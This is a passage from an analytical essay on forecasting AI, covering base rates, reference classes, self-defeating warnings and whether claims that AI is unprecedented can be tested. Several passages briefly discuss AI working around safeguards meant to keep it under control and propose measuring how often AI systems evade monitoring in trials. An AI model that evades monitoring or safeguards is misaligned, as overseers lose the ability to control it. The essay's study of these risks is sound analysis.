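Either figure is only a starting point. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes reference class forecasting, in which a planner chooses a class of past projects, works out how their results were distributed and places the new project in that distribution. This moves the planner's best guess towards the class average, though evidence about the new case can still outweigh that average. Suppose an AI forecaster has evidence that is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. From a base rate of 15 per cent, the odds go from 15:85 to 75:85, a probability of 47 per cent. From 30 per cent, they go from 30:70 to 150:70, or 68 per cent. The correction for feedback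 matters most for claims with evidence of about this strength. For claims about what a machine will do, though, the scored technology forecasts are a closer reference class than financial claims, even after adjustment.

### Errors that don't need a market

In the example, 65 failures remain after the correction, and a sceptic can argue that these are the ones to learn from. Overconfidence, short memories and promoters will spoil forecasts in any field.

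Large projects provide good evidence that forecasters can overlook base rates even when no market is involved. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish in about two years. When Kahneman asked about similar teams, one member recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years, yet this member had just given a much more hopeful estimate. The team took eight years to finish.

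Promoters' forecasts are a further source of error. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) argues that governments tend to build the infrastructure that looks best on paper, which is often the infrastructure with the most underestimated costs. AI companies likewise raise money on forecasts of what their systems will do, and investors hear most from the companies with the boldest forecasts.

"This time is different" has a close equivalent in project management. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg calls it "uniqueness bias", the tendency of managers to see their own project as singular and so to think they have little to learn from others. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) cites research in which managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than other managers. That is a correlation, and unusual projects may simply be harder. The paper also distinguishes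 local from global uniqueness. A city's first underground railway is new to the city, but it is a mistake to think it is new to the world. Data centres and product launches also have many precedents, but an AI system that outperformed every human researcher would be new to the world.

This reply is the hardest for AI forecasters to escape, but it doesn't show which way they will err. Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow, and the truth can fall on either side. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, organised by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters underestimated AI's progress on two hard tests and experts underestimated it even more. Since most errors about AI capability in recent years have been underestimates, someone who corrects for overconfidence should widen the range of forecast dates at both ends, not just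 make the dates later.

### Targets that adapt

Another objection is that the reply to the sceptics relies on the wrong distinction, between financial markets and physical technology. A claim becomes unreliable when its target adapts to it, and some physical technologies also have targets that adapt.

Penicillin is the best-known example. *The Silent Pandemic* (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026) recounts that in 1940, before doctors could prescribe the drug, Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain identified bacteria with an enzyme that inactivated it. Alexander Fleming, its discoverer, warned in his 1945 Nobel speech that taking too little of it could make microbes resistant. At London's Hammersmith Hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the resistant share of staphylococcus strains rose from 12.5 per cent in April 1946 to 38 per cent in June 1947, and she reported 59 per cent in 1948.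 She wrote that many people had come to see the drug as a kind of charm. *The changing epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus?* (Chambers, 2001) estimates that a quarter of hospital strains were resistant within about six years of the drug's introduction, and a quarter of strains outside hospitals within 15 to 20. The claim that penicillin killed staphylococci was correct in 1943 but later no longer held for many strains, because so many doctors had acted on it, even though the drug's chemistry had not changed.

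By this standard, AI forecasts differ in whether their targets can adapt. A theorem can't, but banks will improve their defences against the criminals who are forecast to break into them using AI. A forecast that existing safeguards will keep AI under control also has an adaptive target if the AI can work around them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare such safeguards to the filters that catch fraudulent emails. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that ordinary computer security assumes an opponent with limited resources, and that a hostile superintelligence would be more like a foreign intelligence service. If so, confidence in today's safeguards could fail much as confidence in penicillin did, and the financial record would be a better guide to claims that AI is safe than to claims about what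 it can do.

### How long a mistake can last

Trading can make some true claims stop being true, but it also gives people a reason to drop false ones, because a fund that follows a useless trading rule will eventually lose money and clients. A forecaster who is wrong about the year 2100 doesn't lose money for it, so forecasts about machines may stay wrong for longer.

The punishment depends on repetition. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, argues that investors who repeatedly see a famous forecaster's advice distort prices will learn to allow for the distortion. A politician who warns of a rare disaster, or a ship's captain who steers around icebergs, doesn't give an audience enough events to learn from.

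Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters answering separate sets of questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, but gives 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. This affects only about one question in a hundred, and lowers the score only slightly on each. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, the average difference in score is around 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, which is far smaller than the variation due to luck. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would score higher, or about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses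 squared errors.

Those numbers are so large because the comparison mixes rare events with everything else. Testing the rare events separately takes far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1 per cent were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a few hundred questions would be enough to reveal exaggeration this large. But it is hard to find questions that resemble human extinction closely enough for the result to apply to it.

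The reply is therefore persuasive for long-run forecasts of AI's effects on society, whether hopeful, fearful or dismissive. It is much less persuasive for forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, because those prove right or wrong about as quickly as market forecasts do.

### Claims of safety and claims of danger

Reinhart and Rogoff's syndrome is a belief that crises happen to other people, and someone who forecasts an AI catastrophe believes nearly the opposite. On this view, the financial record is a warning against complacency, and the people who resemble the mortgage analysts of 2005 are those who say that AI will probably cause no disaster because nothing like it ever has.

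The AI Futures Project gives a more recent example. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the exponential curve and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that the world seldom changes so quickly and doubted the worst forecasts, even if they couldn't say exactly why. The growthers were right, though the project concedes that other scares came to nothing, including one about Halley's Comet in 1910. It argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of being safe.

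That is sound advice about how to act, but it is weak evidence that a catastrophe is coming. People were also complacent in the many years when no financial crisis followed, so we can't infer much from complacency about how likely a disaster is. A forecast of catastrophe is still a novelty claim, since it implies that humanity's long record of surviving its own inventions is about to end. Financial pessimists have also made plenty of mistakes, often by predicting a crisis years too early.

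Uncertainty doesn't automatically favour one policy, either. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know that if forecasts about AI risk are as unreliable as they say. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the danger proved negligible. The reader agreed, but wanted the same policies to work if the danger proved high.

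### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Past alarms look unreliable partly because people acted on some of them and prevented what they predicted. Levmore begins with the biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh. Its people repented, and the city survived. Similarly, a teacher tells a student to expect to fail an exam, the student studies harder and passes, and other students stop taking the teacher's warnings seriously.

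The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this the prophet's paradox: the more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit its author gets afterwards. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), he describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as an example of exaggerated alarm. The predicted harm didn't happen partly because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut the chemicals responsible.

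When people act on warnings, they distort the record of those warnings, just as arbitrage distorts the record of trading rules, and the same arithmetic can correct for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 warnings came true. People averted another 20 disasters by acting on the warnings, and 2 of the 10 happened only because of the warning, as when a rumour starts a bank run. If nobody had heard the warnings, 28 of the 100 predicted disasters would have happened, the 20 that were averted and 8 of the 10 that came true.

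But anyone whose alarm failed can claim to be one of the 20. Levmore says that we can properly test a prophet only if people ignore or never hear the prediction, or if it concerns a natural event that would have happened anyway. A partial test is to compare places that acted with similar places that didn't. Before the year 2000, for example, Italy and Russia did much less than the United States to prepare their computers for the new date, yet had few serious failures. That suggests some of the American effort was unnecessary, though Italy and Russia also used software that firms elsewhere had already repaired. This kind of comparison could work for local harms from AI, such as fraud, but not for a catastrophe that reached every country at once.

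Levmore finds self-defeating predictions in markets too. Suppose a celebrated investor such as Warren Buffett says that private equity, which buys stakes in companies that aren't on the stock market, is overpriced. Investors withdraw money, so the funds can buy fewer companies. Suppose they would have bought ten, with returns of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 per cent, for an average of 11 per cent. With half the money they buy only the best five, and Buffett's prediction of poor returns has raised the average to 16 per cent. Levmore calls the argument theoretical because too many other things affect private equity's returns for it to be tested.

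He also doubts that the paradox always leads to too little caution. A politician who ignores a danger may lose office when it strikes, and the student who passes may thank the teacher. Some warnings bring about what they predict. If a leader warns that a neighbour is arming and builds up the army in response, the neighbour may start to arm. In the same way, a warning that a rival country is about to build dangerous AI could speed up development in both countries.

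### Asteroids and financial crises

After 2008 the economist Steve Williamson defended his profession for not having predicted the financial crisis. He argued that crises are unpredictable by nature, because people who saw one coming would trade on the prediction. The economist Noah Smith replied in a post on his blog Noahpinion, *Has Steve Williamson proved that our Universe is non-causal?* (2011), using the example of a large asteroid. If nobody can stop it, share prices fall soon after astronomers confirm its path, and it still hits on the predicted day. If governments can deflect it, there is no impact, but the astronomers were right about what would have happened otherwise. Smith calls this a contingent prediction and thinks economists should try to make such predictions about crises.

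One reader objected that a financial crisis consists of falling prices, so a forecast that everyone believed would bring the crash forward, as in Popper's example. Falling prices would not change when the asteroid arrived. Smith answered that a crisis could instead mean a wave of defaults. A good forecast would then make the wave smaller by lowering prices gradually and giving firms time to prepare. He thought it more likely that people who saw a crisis far enough ahead would prevent it altogether.

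Forecasts of AI catastrophe are contingent predictions too, since the people who make them usually want someone to act. But they lack the kind of evidence that supports the asteroid forecast. Astronomers can use the thousands of small impacts they have observed to estimate how often larger ones occur, and data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how large an impact would wreck agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as an exception because the system is purely physical, whereas AI risk depends on future inventions and on how people govern them.

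Another of their readers pointed out that "if nobody acts" has no clear meaning for AI, as it does for an asteroid. People have to act for AI to exist at all, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway, because customers want products that do as they are told. A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe "without further action" therefore has to say which safety work counts as further action.

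In their later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI catastrophe, which they call a speculative risk, to an asteroid. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and they think the risk from AI may likewise prove to be zero. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty lies in how events will unfold. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, argues that AI belongs with nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of decisions about how to use it rather than on a single path that can be measured. The AI Futures Project adds that people don't agree on the probability of nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per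 cent, yet governments still prepare for one.

### Can anyone test "AI is different"?

If AI has no close precedent, a forecaster can use this to dismiss any base rate. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who warn of AI catastrophe of doing so. When told that humans have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, they answer that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human population. When told that a shortage of computing power will slow AI's self-improvement, they answer that a clever enough system would find a way round the shortage.

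AgentMa calls the premise self-sealing. Its defenders say no past cases apply to superintelligence, assume that enough intelligence will overcome any obstacle, and describe the future system so loosely that it can differ from present AI in whatever way their argument needs. No observation of present AI can then count against the premise, which AgentMa thinks is why people with the same facts give risk estimates as far apart as 1 and 50 per cent. AgentMa adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should do even worse.

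Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable model, as in asteroid forecasting. They find neither for human extinction from AI, since we can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. Forecasters are left with personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. *Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies a deeper obstacle, that people can't imagine all the events they would need to give probabilities to.

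An AI agent commenting on *But AI is Different* argued that putting AI into a reference class is as arbitrary as taking it out, so a confident sceptic makes the same mistake as a confident believer. *AI is not normal technology* objects that if past failed predictions of radical change were enough to refute a new one, no change could ever exceed the largest so far. Both points show that the past can't rule out a catastrophe, but they don't make one likely.

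Vivek S, replying to AgentMa on the forum, accepts that older technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy. But he doesn't think the history of electricity or television can show whether AI will automate all intellectual work, because neither technology had a clear mechanism for doing so and AI has one. This distinction seems right, provided that the forecaster can describe the mechanism in enough detail for someone to check it.

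In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) argues that probabilities are most useful where reference classes are missing, because they let people compare beliefs and see who is repeatedly surprised. In one of her examples, a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a certain AI-assisted cyberattack at 1 per cent. Hickman says the sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe might rise to one in a thousand if the attack happens. That is inconsistent with the first two estimates, because the chance of a catastrophe given the attack can't exceed the original chance of a catastrophe divided by the chance of the attack, which is one in ten thousand. The mistake supports her case, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only called both events "very unlikely".

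*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) suggests a more careful way to choose a reference class, which is to pick a forecasting method that is well calibrated on the set of cases one cares about. Events in that set that the method gives a 20 per cent chance should happen about 20 per cent of the time. This can work for AI test results, which arrive every few months, but not for extinction, because there are no such cases to calibrate on.

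Present systems have already provided evidence on one of AgentMa's examples. In May 2026 the post said that current AI showed no sign of improving itself. METR's November estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic is very uncertain, but it bears directly on a claim that AgentMa had thought no data could test. Forecasters could test their claims about control in the same way. For instance, they could say in advance how often AI systems should evade monitoring in trials if people are likely to lose control of them. If the systems evaded it less often, the forecasters would have to lower their estimates of the risk. AgentMa's criticism still applies to any forecaster who can't name a result that would lower their estimate.
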